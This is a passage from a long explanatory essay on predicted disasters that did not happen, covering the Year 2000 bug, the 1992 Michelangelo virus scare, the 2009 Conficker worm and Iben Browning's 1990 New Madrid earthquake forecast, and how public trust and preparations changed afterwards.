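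As a rough test using the Inland Revenue's numbers, a £30 million repair that prevents a £300 million failure is worth buying if the chance of failure without it is above one in ten. The chance was probably well above that for a large tax or payroll system full of two-digit dates, although a system that "needed fixing" might only have printed the wrong year.

The same test gives the opposite answer for embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and factory equipment. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2–3% of them to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, according to the Senate committee, testing had cut the estimate to 0.001%. At that rate, checking a chip is worth the money only if its failure would cost at least 100,000 times as much as the check. Koskinen's favourite example was lifts, which engineers thought were at risk until about a year of testing showed that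 they were not.

Quiggin argued that a device that depended critically on knowing the date would already have failed whenever someone changed its battery, because a loss of power resets the clock. He was right about most chips. But people had to inspect the systems to learn that the faults that mattered in industrial plants were usually in the control computers that collected data from the chips, as Koskinen explained with the example of airport runway lights.

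Quiggin restated his case in a 2006 blog post, *The misallocation of scepticism*, and people who had worked on the bug replied in the comments. Nathan Williams recalled seeing about 10,000 separate date faults during eight months at an auditing firm, but said most would not have crashed a computer and called them noise compared with ordinary software bugs. A commenter called Cian argued that fix on failure, or repairing systems only once they fail, doesn't work when many connected systems fail together, because every company then needs the same few experts in old programming languages. Michael Sullivan, who managed computers at a small company, had spent about a day on an audit and ordered extra stock. He thought fix on failure was the right plan for any system that was not both critical and highly automated. These are six-year-old memories from people who chose to comment. They describe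 a real fault that was rarely dangerous outside large, connected systems, which is closer to Quiggin's view than some of them seemed to think.

### Italy and the other late starters

Italy had probably done more than its critics knew. Shortly before January 1, 2000, the Cooperation Center predicted that errors would do only limited damage to national services. Kazim Isfahani, an analyst at Giga Information Group, told Computerworld that it was "ridiculous" to believe that Italy and Spain were suddenly ready. The Center was right about the outcome, and it explained that countries could catch up so fast because repairs had become much cheaper. Repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of business code in 1996, and by the end automated tools had cut this to a few cents. If that means three to five cents, the price fell by a factor of 20 to nearly 70.

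Late starters also got help. Motorola paid overtime for support that kept paging and radio networks in Italy running over the new year, according to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*. Elsewhere, organisations set their clocks back, switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on hand, and the Senate committee thought this had also prevented failures. Setting clocks back was cheap and worked on the night, though it did not fix the underlying fault.

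Spending still varied greatly between countries. The Cooperation Center compared 50 of them, adjusting for the number of automated systems in each, and its index ran from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. The Center argued that countries more dependent on computers had spent proportionately more, but the index already allows for the number of systems. Cheaper late repairs could account for much of the gap, and Swedish systems may have been more complicated. Bulgarians may also have left a lot of work undone without serious consequences.

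Quiggin asked why, if late starters could copy from others, Australia should not have done so too. Koskinen answered that large organisations could not wait. US federal agencies began coordinated work in 1995 and were still busy in mid-1999, and he said the big banks would never have finished if everyone had waited until early 1999. This is a good argument for big banks, and somebody had to write the tools and test the lifts first, but it is weaker for a medium-sized company in Brisbane, which could have left its lifts alone until others had tested theirs.

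Italy did have failures. The Senate committee listed court systems that failed in Naples and Venice, a court in Bari that lost its 1999 data, and faults in 20 small town governments. It also reported malfunctions at more than 15% of small businesses in France, compared with computer failures at about 5% of private firms in Britain, where the government had campaigned hard among smaller companies. Better preparation in Britain would produce this difference, but the two surveys may well have asked different questions of different kinds of firm.

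Counts of failures by country are close to useless because many failures went unreported. Thirty-two countries, among them Australia, Britain and Germany, reported no incidents on the Cooperation Center's website, although the Senate committee knew of many from reliable news services. In Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Senator Bob Bennett, the committee's chairman, said people abroad had kept quiet out of embarrassment. An anonymous engineer at a large American money manager said in a letter to *Scientific American* that his industry kept quiet too. His firm had been having minor date failures since the last days of December, and he put the chance of anyone reporting them publicly near zero, partly because of the lawyers.

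Widespread public concern about the bug was not limited to English-speaking countries, although Quiggin wrote that it was and blamed their shared news and their habit of suing. In December 1999 Ipsos (1999) asked people in 21 countries and territories what damage they expected. Among those with an opinion, 37% in both the United States and Britain expected at least some economic damage, compared with 42% in Italy, 62% in France, 70% in Japan and 76% in South Korea. People in English-speaking countries may have been more frightened earlier, before the reassurance campaigns, but by the end they were among the calmest. The big spenders were not all English-speaking either, since Sweden topped the Cooperation Center's index.

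The comparison between countries refutes the forecasts of collapse. On 28 December 1999, 70% of Americans told Gallup that major problems were likely in other countries, but none occurred on that scale. John Hamre, the US deputy defence secretary, said that Pentagon analysts may have assumed that the rest of the world did business the way Americans did. But the small number of reported failures in Italy doesn't show how much the repairs in New York achieved, because nobody knows how much work the Italians did, how much of it relied on fixes made elsewhere, or how many failures they did not report.

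### What would have settled it

Evidence that could have helped settle the dispute existed for a while. Before repairing a system, careful organisations set a copy's clock forward to 2000 and recorded what happened. An independent auditor could have drawn a few hundred of these test records at random, sorted the faults by whether they would have stopped a service, produced wrong figures or only misprinted a date, and compared the cost of leaving each fault with the cost of repairing it. A *Scientific American* reader ran a tiny test of this kind at home by leaving an old computer unrepaired. It rolled over to 2000 correctly, but two of its main programs failed at midnight. Test records would not show what happens when thousands of systems fail in the same week. To learn that, investigators would have needed compulsory failure reports from similar organisations, such as banks of the same size,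 that had started repair work at different times.

Quiggin found no serious evaluation of this kind. Australia published a 17-page report, which he called self-congratulatory, and the President's Council published about 30 pages plus appendices. The Senate committee concluded that "the level of effort was justified". All three came from people who had pressed for the work or run it, though Quiggin also had a stake, having publicly expressed scepticism in 1999. For future cases, he suggested officially appointing somebody to argue against the consensus, like the Catholic Church's "devil's advocate", who once argued against candidates for sainthood. He doubted that this would have stopped the overspending but thought it might have reduced it.

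The repairs to large financial, tax and payroll systems were probably worth the money. Much of the checking of chips and small machines was not, although some checking was needed to find that out. Nobody can say how much of the total spending went to each. Part of the money also bought new equipment that organisations would have needed within a few years anyway, and Koskinen thought this had happened in 20–25% of cases in the federal government.

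### How people remember the bug

In January 2024 YouGov asked Americans aged 30 and over about the Year 2000 bug. Most recalled that other people had been concerned, but few said they had been very worried themselves. Most thought the problem had been exaggerated from the start, rather than a danger that good management had averted. That is nearly the reverse of the CBS result from January 2000, though the questions differed and the youngest people in the later poll had been about five at the time. The preparedness paradox would produce such a shift, because people would forget the repairs but remember that little had gone wrong. But opinion would also shift this way if people had slowly come to accept a view that was largely correct.

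Writers who defend the repairs treat the change as a harmful mistake. George, in *Was the Y2K Bug Real ... or a Hoax?*, argues that people can smirk about the bug only because experts gave early warning and those in power listened. An article in The Conversation goes further and claims that climate change deniers and opponents of vaccination often cite the bug as a reason not to trust experts. That is plausible, but the article gives no figures, and people who already distrust vaccines can cite the bug without having been persuaded by it. The polls here asked only what people thought of the bug, so they are no evidence that it made anyone ignore a later danger. Researchers could test this by reminding a randomly chosen half of a sample about the bug and then asking everyone about a new warning.

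Technicians, at least, kept taking warnings about dates seriously after the quiet rollover. The Senate committee found that organisations were actively preparing for 29 February 2000, which some programs might not have recognised as a leap day. In the 1990s, many programmers had kept two-digit years and told systems to treat the low ones as belonging to the 2000s. George notes that some of these quick fixes caused new faults in 2020. The next date that engineers worry about is in 2038, when the clocks in some older Unix systems will reach the largest value they can store.

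People on both sides of arguments about AI now cite the bug. Those who think the dangers are oversold recall an expensive panic that consultants and the press encouraged. Those who want more precautions recall a threat that governments and companies took seriously in time, and ask why there is less urgency now. Both groups overlook that the bug was unusual in being a known fault with a known date, which anyone who doubted the warning could test by setting a spare computer's clock forward. There is no comparable test for a forecast that AI will reach some level of ability by a given year. The bug therefore gives little guidance on whether such a forecast is right, though it does illustrate how hard it is to judge a precaution afterwards.

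### A repair deadline in 2027

Organisations now face a similar repair deadline. Banks, governments and websites rely on cryptography that a large quantum computer could break, and engineers have begun replacing it with "post-quantum" methods. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first three standards for these methods in 2024, and its draft transition plan would rule out the vulnerable ones after 2035. The US National Security Agency's timetable, CNSA 2.0, is earlier, and generally requires new equipment bought for national security systems to use the new methods from January 2027. In August 2023 the two agencies and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, advised organisations to begin by listing where they use the vulnerable cryptography, much as many had to list their computer systems for the first time before 2000. As in the 1990s, large organisations with a lot of old code cannot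 leave the work to the last month, and those that start late will probably have better tools. The deadlines are less firm than the one in 2000, because officials chose them and nobody knows when an attacker will have a large enough quantum computer. Fix on failure is also a much worse fallback than it was then, because replacing a broken cipher does not protect messages that somebody has already copied and read, and the organisation may never find out that anyone did.

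## The Michelangelo computer virus, 6 March 1992

Michelangelo was a computer virus, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. It wiped the hard disk of any infected IBM-compatible PC that someone started up on 6 March. Unlike the Year 2000 bug, which was an accident, it was sabotage. Nobody has identified its author.

Few PCs were on a network in 1992, so viruses mostly spread by floppy disk. *Memories of the Michelangelo virus* (Cluley, 2012) describes the usual route. Someone left an infected floppy in the drive overnight, and the next morning the PC tried to start from it. The screen showed an error message while the virus copied itself to the part of the hard disk that the machine reads at start-up. After that, it infected every floppy the user put in, unless the disk was write-protected.

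The programmer left no explanation for the date. A delay helps a virus spread, though, because one that destroys its host straight away has little chance to reach other computers. Michelangelo had the rest of the year to spread. Roger Riordan, an Australian antivirus programmer, found the trigger in the code in 1991. He chose the name when a friend born on 6 March mentioned sharing a birthday with the artist.

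Burgess (1992) reported in the Washington Post article *'Michelangelo' Scare Stirs Fears About Computer Viruses* that security experts could check what the virus would do by infecting a test machine and setting its clock forward to 6 March. The date and the damage to an infected machine were therefore certain, but nobody knew how many machines carried the virus.

### How a range became five million

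Press coverage surged in late January 1992, when the PC maker Leading Edge admitted shipping up to 500 infected computers. *Michelangelo fiasco* (Rosenberger, 1992) records the news agencies' subsequent reports day by day. On 29 January, United Press International wrote of "hundreds of thousands" of computers at risk. On 11 February, Reuters put the number at five million, citing John McAfee, who ran a leading antivirus company and chaired the Computer Virus Industry Association. By 2 March, the Associated Press (AP) was stating that the virus lay dormant in "an estimated 5 million" PCs.

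McAfee blamed the reporters. "I said, '50,000 to 5 million, take your pick,' and they did," he told Smith in *The Little Virus That Didn't*, a post-mortem on the press coverage. In Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee & Michelangelo*, a former colleague remembers him telling a reporter that the number could be 5,000 or five million and that there was no data to decide between them. Either range was an admission that he did not know. Once the agencies dropped the lower figure, readers got a confident forecast of disaster, and a source loses far more trust when a confident forecast fails.

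The record does not fully support McAfee's defence. On 2 March he told viewers of the *Today* show that "there are over a million systems infected now". Vice's *How the Michelangelo Virus Infected Us* (2012) dates the range of 50,000 to five million to a couple of days after that broadcast and three weeks after the Reuters story. A product manager at Central Point Software, a competitor, also gave five million as the possible total. Klaus Brunnstein, a virus expert at Hamburg University, said the virus was believed to have infected a quarter of American PCs, or about 15 million.

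Charles Rutstein, a researcher at the National Computer Security Association, told reporters to expect no more than 10,000 infected machines worldwide. A careful reader of the Washington Post could have reached a similar estimate in mid-February. Burgess quoted Rutstein's colleague David Stang, who thought that about one in 1,000 computers at large companies had any virus, and that Michelangelo made up a tiny fraction of those. Applied to the roughly 60 million IBM-compatible PCs, Stang's rate implied about 60,000 machines infected with any virus. Homes and small offices may have been worse protected, but not by enough to bring the total to five million.

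McAfee said he based his projection on a study that had found the virus on 15% of computers at 600 sites. That figure is hard to reconcile with IBM's measurements. In *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, IBM's Kephart and White tracked a large group of corporate PCs and found that about 0.1% of them caught any virus from outside in the last quarter of 1991. They also discussed a survey in which the research firm Dataquest asked about 600 organisations, with some 618,000 PCs between them, whether they had ever found a virus. Of these organisations, 63% had. Newspapers reported this as 63% of computer users, which by Kephart and White's estimate made the problem look about 1,000 times worse than it was.

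McAfee's 15% may have been the same mistake. If 15% of sites, rather than computers, had found Michelangelo, and the sites were about as large as Dataquest's, then 90 of 600 sites had it. Four infected machines at each, roughly what Kephart and White thought typical of poorly protected organisations, would make 360 out of about 600,000, or 0.06%. At that rate, 36,000 of 60 million PCs would have been infected, which is below even McAfee's lower figure. Smith does not name the study, so this is a guess, but it shows how much the estimate depended on the difference between infected sites and infected computers, which no news agency explained.

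### What users did

Many people prepared. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) reports that people queued around the block for antivirus software and shops sold out in the week before the date. *Software Hard Sell* (Quittner, 1992) reports that Egghead Software, a large discount retailer, said its antivirus sales rose 3,000%, and that an executive at Norton, a leading brand, reported a fivefold rise. Neither gave the number of copies sold, and a 3,000% rise from a small base may not be many. But users of the online service CompuServe downloaded antivirus programs 49,000 times in one week, and Symantec, which owned Norton, said it had given away more than 250,000 copies of a program that removed only Michelangelo.

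There were free ways to avoid the damage, too. Magid (1992), in *Michelangelo Virus Is Alive and Virulent, Waiting for March 6*, told Los Angeles Times readers that they could leave the PC off that day, set its clock to 7 March, or start it on 5 March and leave it running for two days. Magid later pointed out that the last option was risky, because a power cut on 6 March would restart the machine that day. A power cut shut down 1,200 cash machines in New York on 6 March, and customers blamed the virus.

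The warning did not reach everyone. Larry Myers, a computer consultant in Missouri, told the Southeast Missourian that he had visited four clients two days before 6 March and three had never heard of Michelangelo (*Michelangelo virus may hit systems today*, 1992). The virus was a real danger to people like these. Myers had found it that week on a doctor's PC, and only because the doctor's software supplier had phoned to warn about it.

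No known poll surveyed the public before and after the date. The closest evidence is IBM's record of virus incidents on several hundred thousand corporate PCs. White and colleagues found that reports rose sharply in the two weeks before 6 March because people were looking for viruses, and that they found the older Stoned virus about three times as often as Michelangelo. Reports then fell below their earlier level for a few months, partly because companies had already found infections they would otherwise have found in April or May.

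### What happened on the day

The damage was small. AT&T lost data on two of its roughly 250,000 PCs. The worst reports came from South Africa, where a virus helpline counted about 1,350 of the roughly 2,000 damaged computers reported worldwide by the night of 6 March, according to USA Today's *Decisionline* (1992). Reporters who later tried to trace victims found a few thousand, but that count included 2,400 at the New Jersey Institute of Technology that a newspaper had reported by mistake. The institute had only 400 computers with any virus, and few of those had Michelangelo.

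McAfee now put the total at 10,000 cases, based on the calls he had received from victims and a guess that 5% of victims had called him. That implies about 500 calls. If half the victims had called him, the same calls would mean 1,000 cases. Alan Solomon, a British antivirus developer, estimated 5,000 to 10,000, but it is not clear how. Some of the supposed victims must have had broken disks instead. White and colleagues had estimated that ordinary faults would cause about as many hard disk failures that day as the virus.

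Press coverage had begun to grow skeptical before 6 March. On 4 March, after angry calls from virus experts, the AP started to write about the fear rather than the threat. It quoted Peter Tippett, chairman of an antivirus company, who said people were more likely to spill coffee on their keyboards. On 6 March its reporter Bart Ziegler called the day "a dud" and noted that many of the projections had come from companies that stood to benefit. The Los Angeles Times printed McAfee's figure of five million on 4 March, then on 7 March ran a Reuters story comparing the virus to a common cold. CNN had sent a crew to McAfee's offices to film the expected disaster.

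Some reporters had been sceptical all along. Smith praised John Markoff of the New York Times and Walter Mossberg of the Wall Street Journal, and in mid-February Burgess had questioned the estimates of millions. In October 1989, computer users had prepared for another virus set to trigger on a particular date. The University of California at Irvine found no sign of it on several thousand PCs (Los Angeles Times, 1989), but this did little to restrain the press in 1992.

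### Had publicity saved the data?

McAfee thought the press deserved a medal. John Schneidawind of USA Today said that "everyone's PC would have crashed" without the coverage, and California's computer information manager also credited the hype. Smith thought the press had fallen for predictions from people who stood to profit. Rick Gladstone, an AP editor, admitted that "some of us in the press were suckered".

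This is the preparedness paradox again, but the evidence is better than it was for the Year 2000 bug, because a virus scan reveals whether the threat was there as well as removing it. If five million PCs had been infected, more than 80 in every 1,000 would have had the virus. IBM's sample had well under one incident per 1,000 PCs for all viruses combined, even during the fortnight when people were searching hardest. The companies in the sample were better protected than most, and nobody collected scan results from homes, but the gap is still far too large for preparation to explain, so there were never five million infected PCs.

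Publicity did save some data, such as the Missouri doctor's. Rutstein told the press that the virus was "overhyped, without question", but in an online message to a McAfee employee he called for a round of applause for the company and said that saving one critical hospital machine would justify the hype. White and colleagues were less forgiving, because people had spent "vast sums of money and time" on a much smaller danger than they had been led to believe.

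### Forecasters who sold the remedy

McAfee had an obvious financial interest in the forecast. His company expected more than $20 million in revenue that year, and Quittner reported that venture capitalists had recently invested $10 million and were waiting to sell shares to the public. The company went public that October and raised $42 million. McAfee denied gaining from exaggeration. He said he had never contacted a reporter, and that the scare had cost him money because his staff spent their time advising people who had not paid. The claim about losing money is partly plausible, since about 90% of people who used such try-before-you-buy software never paid for it. But corporate licences brought in $3,250 to $20,000 each, and his sales agent said the phones were jammed.

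Selling antivirus software does not seem to have determined what people forecast. Tippett and Solomon sold it too, and both played down the danger. The highest estimate came from Brunnstein, an academic whose university gave its removal tool away.

Financial interest doesn't fully explain the backlash either. Burgess reported in February that some users suspected antivirus firms of stoking fear to build a market, and that Martin Tibor, a data recovery consultant, had admitted calling reporters partly in the hope of business. He got one client. The stories continued anyway. Once the date had passed quietly, reporters who had repeated the five million estimate needed an explanation, and they found one in McAfee's business. Year 2000 consultants later faced the same accusation. The anger began only when the forecast failed. The money probably made it worse, and it led people to call a wrong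 estimate fraud.

The industry's reputation suffered lasting damage, at least among specialists. A contributor to Virus Bulletin's *The Real Virus Problem* (December 1993) wrote that after Michelangelo people saw the industry's predictions as "self-serving at best". Cluley, who worked for Solomon in 1992, also thinks the episode harmed trust in antivirus companies. Both are insiders, and the public may have cared less.

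The virus was still circulating and would trigger every 6 March. In 1993 and 1994 the date fell on a weekend, when most office computers were off. Before the first weekday anniversary, in 1995, The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer Virus Update* (1995) found the fear of 1992 largely absent. Businesses had installed protection, but many home users had not. A few people lost data in later years. Infosecurity Magazine suggests that some may have gone without antivirus software because they had heard that Michelangelo was hype, though many home users had never had any to give up.

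### Conficker, 1 April 2009

Several dated virus warnings followed, and the best documented concerned Conficker, a worm that spread over networks without anyone passing on a disk. By early 2009 it had infected several million Windows computers. Each day infected machines tried a list of 250 web addresses, looking for new instructions from the worm's creators. Researchers who analysed the code found that from 1 April the latest version would pick 500 addresses a day from a list of 50,000.

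On 1 April 2009 the Conficker worm changed where it looked for instructions. Its code contained no order to destroy anything that day, but many people expected a disaster. Snopes, the fact-checking site, recorded fears that the worm would wipe millions of computers or disable large parts of the internet. The Los Angeles Times' *April 1 damage from Conficker worm not likely to catch up* (2009) reported that publicists for security companies flooded technology reporters with offers of comment on 31 March, and compared the language to that of the Year 2000 scare.

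Some experts were much more careful about the Conficker worm than in 1992. Hypponen (2009), in *The Conficker Mystery*, reprinted a question-and-answer sheet from before the worm's trigger date, 1 April. Asked whether something really bad would happen that day, he answered "No, not really." Asked whether there would be media hype, he said there always was when a widespread worm had a date trigger, and listed five earlier cases, starting with Michelangelo. He advised people to make sure their PCs were clean before the date, and said there was no point in switching them off on the day.

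Institutions did more than users could. Security companies, internet address registrars and researchers formed the Conficker Working Group, which blocked the addresses the worm was due to contact. Several firms offered free information on protection. Judging by *The Week After Conflicted About Conficker* (Sawyer, 2009), ordinary users mostly asked for advice, and Sawyer grew annoyed at how many people wanted to know what would happen. Criminals set up malicious pages to catch worried people searching for help.

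About 1.1 million infected PCs contacted the new addresses on 1 April, according to one security centre's count reported in *Conficker's Big Day Passes Quietly, but Was It Really a Bust?* (Prince, 2009), but nothing visible happened. On 8 April, the worm's creators sent out an update through direct links between infected machines, a method they could have used on any day. Hypponen's company then saw criminals selling a fake antivirus product, SpywareProtect2009, on infected computers.

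By then the press had largely moved on. The Japan Times' *The Conficker bug fizzles* (2009), published the day after the update, warned that the quiet day might make users careless. Hayes (2009), in *The reverberating sound of Y2k in 2009*, feared that people would call Conficker a hoax, as they had the Year 2000 bug, and that this would make it more dangerous. Neither had evidence that users were becoming less careful. The security expert Bruce Schneier thought the date was the mistake. In *How the Great Conficker Panic Hacked into Human Credulity*, he called the date "more hype than reality" and said Conficker was one of many dangerous worms but had attracted so much press because it came with a date.

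## The earthquake forecast for New Madrid, 3 December 1990

Some commentators feared that Conficker's quiet day would make computer users careless, but they had no way of checking. There is better evidence from an earthquake forecast for the Mississippi valley in December 1990. John Farley, a sociologist at Southern Illinois University at Edwardsville, surveyed residents of three areas of Missouri before the forecast date, again two months after it, and finally in May 1993. According to the publisher's description of his book, nobody had previously followed the response to an earthquake prediction past its date. The case is also easier to judge than the Year 2000 bug, because no precaution can stop an earthquake, so nobody could credit the quiet day to good preparation.

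The New Madrid fault zone is named after a town of about 3,300 people in south-east Missouri. In the winter of 1811–12 the zone produced three earthquakes of about magnitude 8, which levelled the town and toppled chimneys in Louisville, 250 miles away. By 1990 seismologists thought there was about a 50% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or larger there within 15 to 30 years, according to *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, US Geological Survey, 1993).

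### A date from the tides

Iben Browning was a business consultant in New Mexico with a doctorate in zoology. He sold a climate newsletter for $225 a year and advised the brokerage PaineWebber. He made his forecast in talks and newsletters rather than in a scientific paper, and an official panel later pieced it together. He gave a 50% chance that an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 would strike the New Madrid region around 2 or 3 December 1990, within a window of 1 to 5 December. He also gave better than even odds of a magnitude 8.2 earthquake in Tokyo, and slightly worse than even odds of a magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 earthquake on the Hayward fault in California. The panel put the chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake at New Madrid in any given two-day period at about 1 in 60,000.

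The Moon and Sun raise tides in solid rock as well as in the sea. Browning thought that an unusually strong tide could set off an earthquake on a fault that was already close to breaking. He calculated which latitudes would feel the strongest pull, then looked within them for places where seismologists were already studying the risk of a large earthquake. He therefore took the location, and apparently the magnitude, from mainstream science. Only the date was his own, and the forecast was probably harder to dismiss because the rest of it was reasonable.

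The tide expected for 3 December 1990 was 0.6% stronger than one in December 1982 and 0.7% weaker than one in December 1964, and neither had triggered a significant earthquake. The extra stress on the rock was about 0.3 millibars, which is less than changes in air pressure often cause. The 179-year tidal cycle that Browning believed had helped to trigger the earthquakes of 1811–12 peaked after they had begun.

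People were impressed by Browning's record, which included a claim to have predicted the San Francisco Bay earthquake of October 1989. A tape of a talk he gave ten days before it shows that he said only that there would probably be several earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more around the world, and maybe "a volcano or two". About 110 earthquakes that large happen every year, or one every three days. He did tell an audience that Mount St Helens would probably erupt within about a week, and six days later it did. But the side of the mountain was already bulging by two metres a day, and geologists were publicly warning of an eruption.

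### Why the panel's rejection did not stop it

On 18 May 1990 a consortium of state emergency agencies asked the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, which advises the director of the USGS, to assess the forecast. The council declined. It had received about 300 predictions since 1977 and investigated only those it considered scientifically serious. On 20 September the USGS asked for a full evaluation. The council's working group wrote its report in less than two weeks and rejected the method, the claimed successes and the forecast. The USGS released the report in St. Louis on 18 October, five months after the consortium's request and about six weeks before the forecast date.

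During those five months, reporters relied on David Stewart, who had a doctorate in geophysics, directed an earthquake centre at Southeast Missouri State University and had until recently run the consortium. In June he sent officials and seismologists a 13-page memo vouching for Browning's record. In July the St. Louis Post-Dispatch quoted him under the headline "Quake Prediction Taken Seriously", and newspapers across the region picked up the story. Stewart said he was unsure about the forecast, but his interest let journalists present it as one side of a scientific debate. On 21 October two newspapers revealed that in the 1970s he had publicised a psychic's prediction of a magnitude 8 earthquake in North Carolina. This damaged his credibility, but people were already preparing.

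Chance helped Browning as well. On 26 September a magnitude 4.7 earthquake shook the area around Cape Girardeau. Nearly 20 earthquakes of about that size had occurred in or near the zone since 1900, but this one seemed to confirm the forecast. In November, NBC showed a two-part drama about an earthquake destroying Los Angeles.

Most seismologists had hoped the story would go away if they ignored it. When they did speak, they tended to say that nobody could predict earthquakes but that a damaging one was always possible. Spence and colleagues think many people took the second half to mean that Browning might be right. A probability such as 1 in 60,000 would have been harder to misread. Emergency agencies handed out hundreds of thousands of leaflets on earthquake safety, but almost none mentioned that experts had rejected the forecast, which made the agencies appear to agree with it.

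School closures had the same effect, and announcements of them kept increasing after the panel reported. Many districts had a financial reason to close, because most states in the region paid schools according to attendance and a district that expected half-empty classrooms would lose money by opening. Parents could not easily tell whether a district was closing for this reason or because it expected an earthquake.

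Only Memphis State University systematically sent out a rebuttal with its leaflets. Spence and colleagues had a "strong, but subjective" impression that people were calmer around Memphis as a result. One of them, Arch Johnston, ran the university's earthquake centre, so this was partly a judgment on his own work. The impression also fits poorly with other evidence. The Peabody Hotel in Memphis, normally full at that time of year, was about 15% full. *How the media covered the “earthquake”* (Weathers, 1991), a Memphis journalist's account, describes cancelled charity events and supermarkets sold out of bottled water, candles and batteries, although some of this may refer to the wider region.

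Seismologists elsewhere remembered the delay. When Ken Ring claimed to predict earthquakes in New Zealand, scientists there rebutted him strongly, but NBR's *Learning from America's Ken Ring moment* still raised the question of whether they should have done so sooner.

### What people did, and whom they blamed

Missouri homeowners paid nearly $22 million to add earthquake cover to their insurance. The insurer State Farm received about 2,000 applications a day in the state before 3 December and about 50 a day afterwards. The drop overstates the loss of interest, because people who had bought cover in November had no reason to apply again in December. A Red Cross chapter in the St. Louis area nearly ran out of its 230,000 preparedness guides. Spence and colleagues also report that closures kept up to 40,000 Missouri pupils out of school, but this must have been an estimate, because they cite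 a newspaper story printed five days before 3 December.

Some people left the region, including a family from Marked Tree, Arkansas, whose house burned down while they were in Nashville. Others came to watch. More than 200 news organisations sent reporters to New Madrid, where the Chamber of Commerce sold T-shirts and a restaurant served "quakeburgers". A week earlier, the editor of the Paducah Sun in Kentucky had banned earthquake stories because his readers were so frightened.

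No earthquake struck New Madrid or the other places Browning had named. The USGS catalogue lists no earthquake of magnitude 6 or more anywhere in the world from 25 November to 10 December, when the usual rate would have produced about five. A listener who had initially given Browning an even chance of being well informed should have lowered that to about 33% after the 50% forecast failed, and to about 11% after all three failed, since Stewart's memo had put the chance of at least one of the earthquakes at 87%.

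Most of the backlash fell on Browning, Stewart and the press. Stewart resigned as director of his centre but kept his teaching post. Martello's *Seismologists Grumble About `Quack' Quake Predictions* quotes Max Wyss, a geologist at the University of Colorado, as saying that seismologists were "very angry with the news media". The Southeast Missourian, a Cape Girardeau newspaper, accepted part of the blame in its editorial *Browning, Stewart took us for ride with quake forecast*, but also criticised scientists for not speaking out sooner and more forcefully. The editorial misdated the panel's October press conference to November, which suggests that the rebuttal had made little impression at the time.

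### Did worry fall below its old level?

Farley interviewed 582 people by telephone in October 1990, and 51% of them said an earthquake was "very likely" in the next 10 to 15 years. In February 1991 only 34.6% said so, according to the Southeast Missourian (1998). The drop may not be a false-alarm effect, because Farley's first survey came too late to show what people had thought before the scare. It took place about six weeks before the forecast date, according to the summary of his research grant on Grantome, after the September tremor and months of headlines. The share giving that answer may have been lower in 1988 than in February 1991, in which case the failed forecast left people more aware of the danger than before.

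The people who changed their answer may also have become more accurate. If the chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake was 50% over 15 to 30 years, and the risk was constant, the chance over 10 to 15 years was about 20% to 50%. That is a serious risk, but "very likely" overstates it unless respondents were also thinking of smaller earthquakes.

By May 1993, fewer than 11% of people in the St. Louis area were "very concerned" about the risk, compared with 20% in Cape Girardeau and a quarter in Sikeston. Concern was higher the closer people lived to New Madrid, as it should have been. Farley found that news coverage fell substantially after December 1990, so people may have stopped worrying because nobody was reminding them, whether or not they felt fooled. David Creech, who ran a pawn and stereo shop in Cape Girardeau and had put up a countdown sign in 1990, thought the reminders had mattered,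 and compared them to the Year 2000 bug in the Southeast Missourian's *The Iben Browning prediction 10 years later and still we wait* (2000).

*Changes in media credibility when a predicted disaster doesn't happen* (Major and Atwood, 1997) tracked how people judged news reports about an earthquake prediction over time. Some came to find the reports more believable, some less, and others did not change their minds. Browning still had a defender in 2000, when Raymond Nabors, who ran a centre that taught the public about the fault, said Browning's date "could be plus or minus a decade", although the margin had been two days.

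### Which preparations lasted

Stored supplies disappeared fastest. In 1998 Dave Hitt, Cape Girardeau County's emergency director, said residents had told him they no longer stockpiled food and that many had let their earthquake kits deteriorate. *Southeast Missourians offer their views on earthquakes, preparedness, insurance*, published in the Standard Democrat, describes a later focus group in which several people had collected supplies for Browning's date, but none had any left. One man said he stored supplies after a tornado or some talk of earthquakes, then used them over the following months until they were gone. Supplies would have been used up this way even without a failed forecast, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss was due to disillusionment.

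A few people kept their supplies after they stopped believing the forecast. Cecelia Gerecke told the Southeast Missourian that she no longer believed anyone could predict an earthquake, but she still stored water and kept it fresh. Jim Watkins, a retired principal, had kept an emergency kit too, and ten years later his water heater was still braced and his pictures were still stuck to the walls with Velcro. Braces and Velcro don't need to be renewed, so they can stay in place after the worry that led someone to install them has faded.

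Households kept earthquake insurance longer than they kept stored food, though the insurance became less generous. An insurance agent in Cape Girardeau said that after the scare, companies started to calculate what a large earthquake would cost them. They raised the usual deductible from about 5% to 10%, and to 15% for brick houses, so the owner of a $100,000 brick house would have to pay the first $15,000 of damage instead of about $5,000. In 2000 most local lenders still required earthquake cover for a home loan, so many households had it regardless of what they thought of Browning.

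The Missouri Department of Insurance found that the earthquake insurance market had later shrunk significantly in the highest-risk part of the state, and by late 2022 only 14% of homes had cover, according to a newspaper column by Jenkins (2022), *After 24 years, it’s time to say farewell to the Standard Democrat*. Price explains this better than the failed 1990 forecast does. The state partly blamed premiums, which had risen 760% in the region since 2000, the Southeast Missourian reported.

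Officials and engineers made the preparations that lasted longest, and these do not depend on residents staying worried. By 1998 Missouri law required schools in high-risk areas to hold earthquake drills, new schools had to meet seismic regulations, and builders typically bolted new homes to their foundations. Commercial buildings in Cape Girardeau needed metal reinforcement so that walls, floors and ceilings would move together. Engineers strengthened hospitals and vulnerable bridges, and the state set up a Seismic Safety Commission, according to Allen's *Earthquakes reinforce need for planning*.

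Browning deserves only part of the credit for the preparations. Seismologists had been warning about the fault since the 1970s, Memphis and St. Louis were already debating building codes, and the San Francisco Bay earthquake of 1989 had sped up planning before most people had heard of him. In 1990 the Federal Emergency Management Agency also published an estimate of the deaths and damage a large earthquake would cause in St. Louis. Allen, who had covered the forecast for the Post-Dispatch, attributes the concern of those years to all of these together. The false forecast probably added urgency to work that was already under way.

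### An official forecast that also missed

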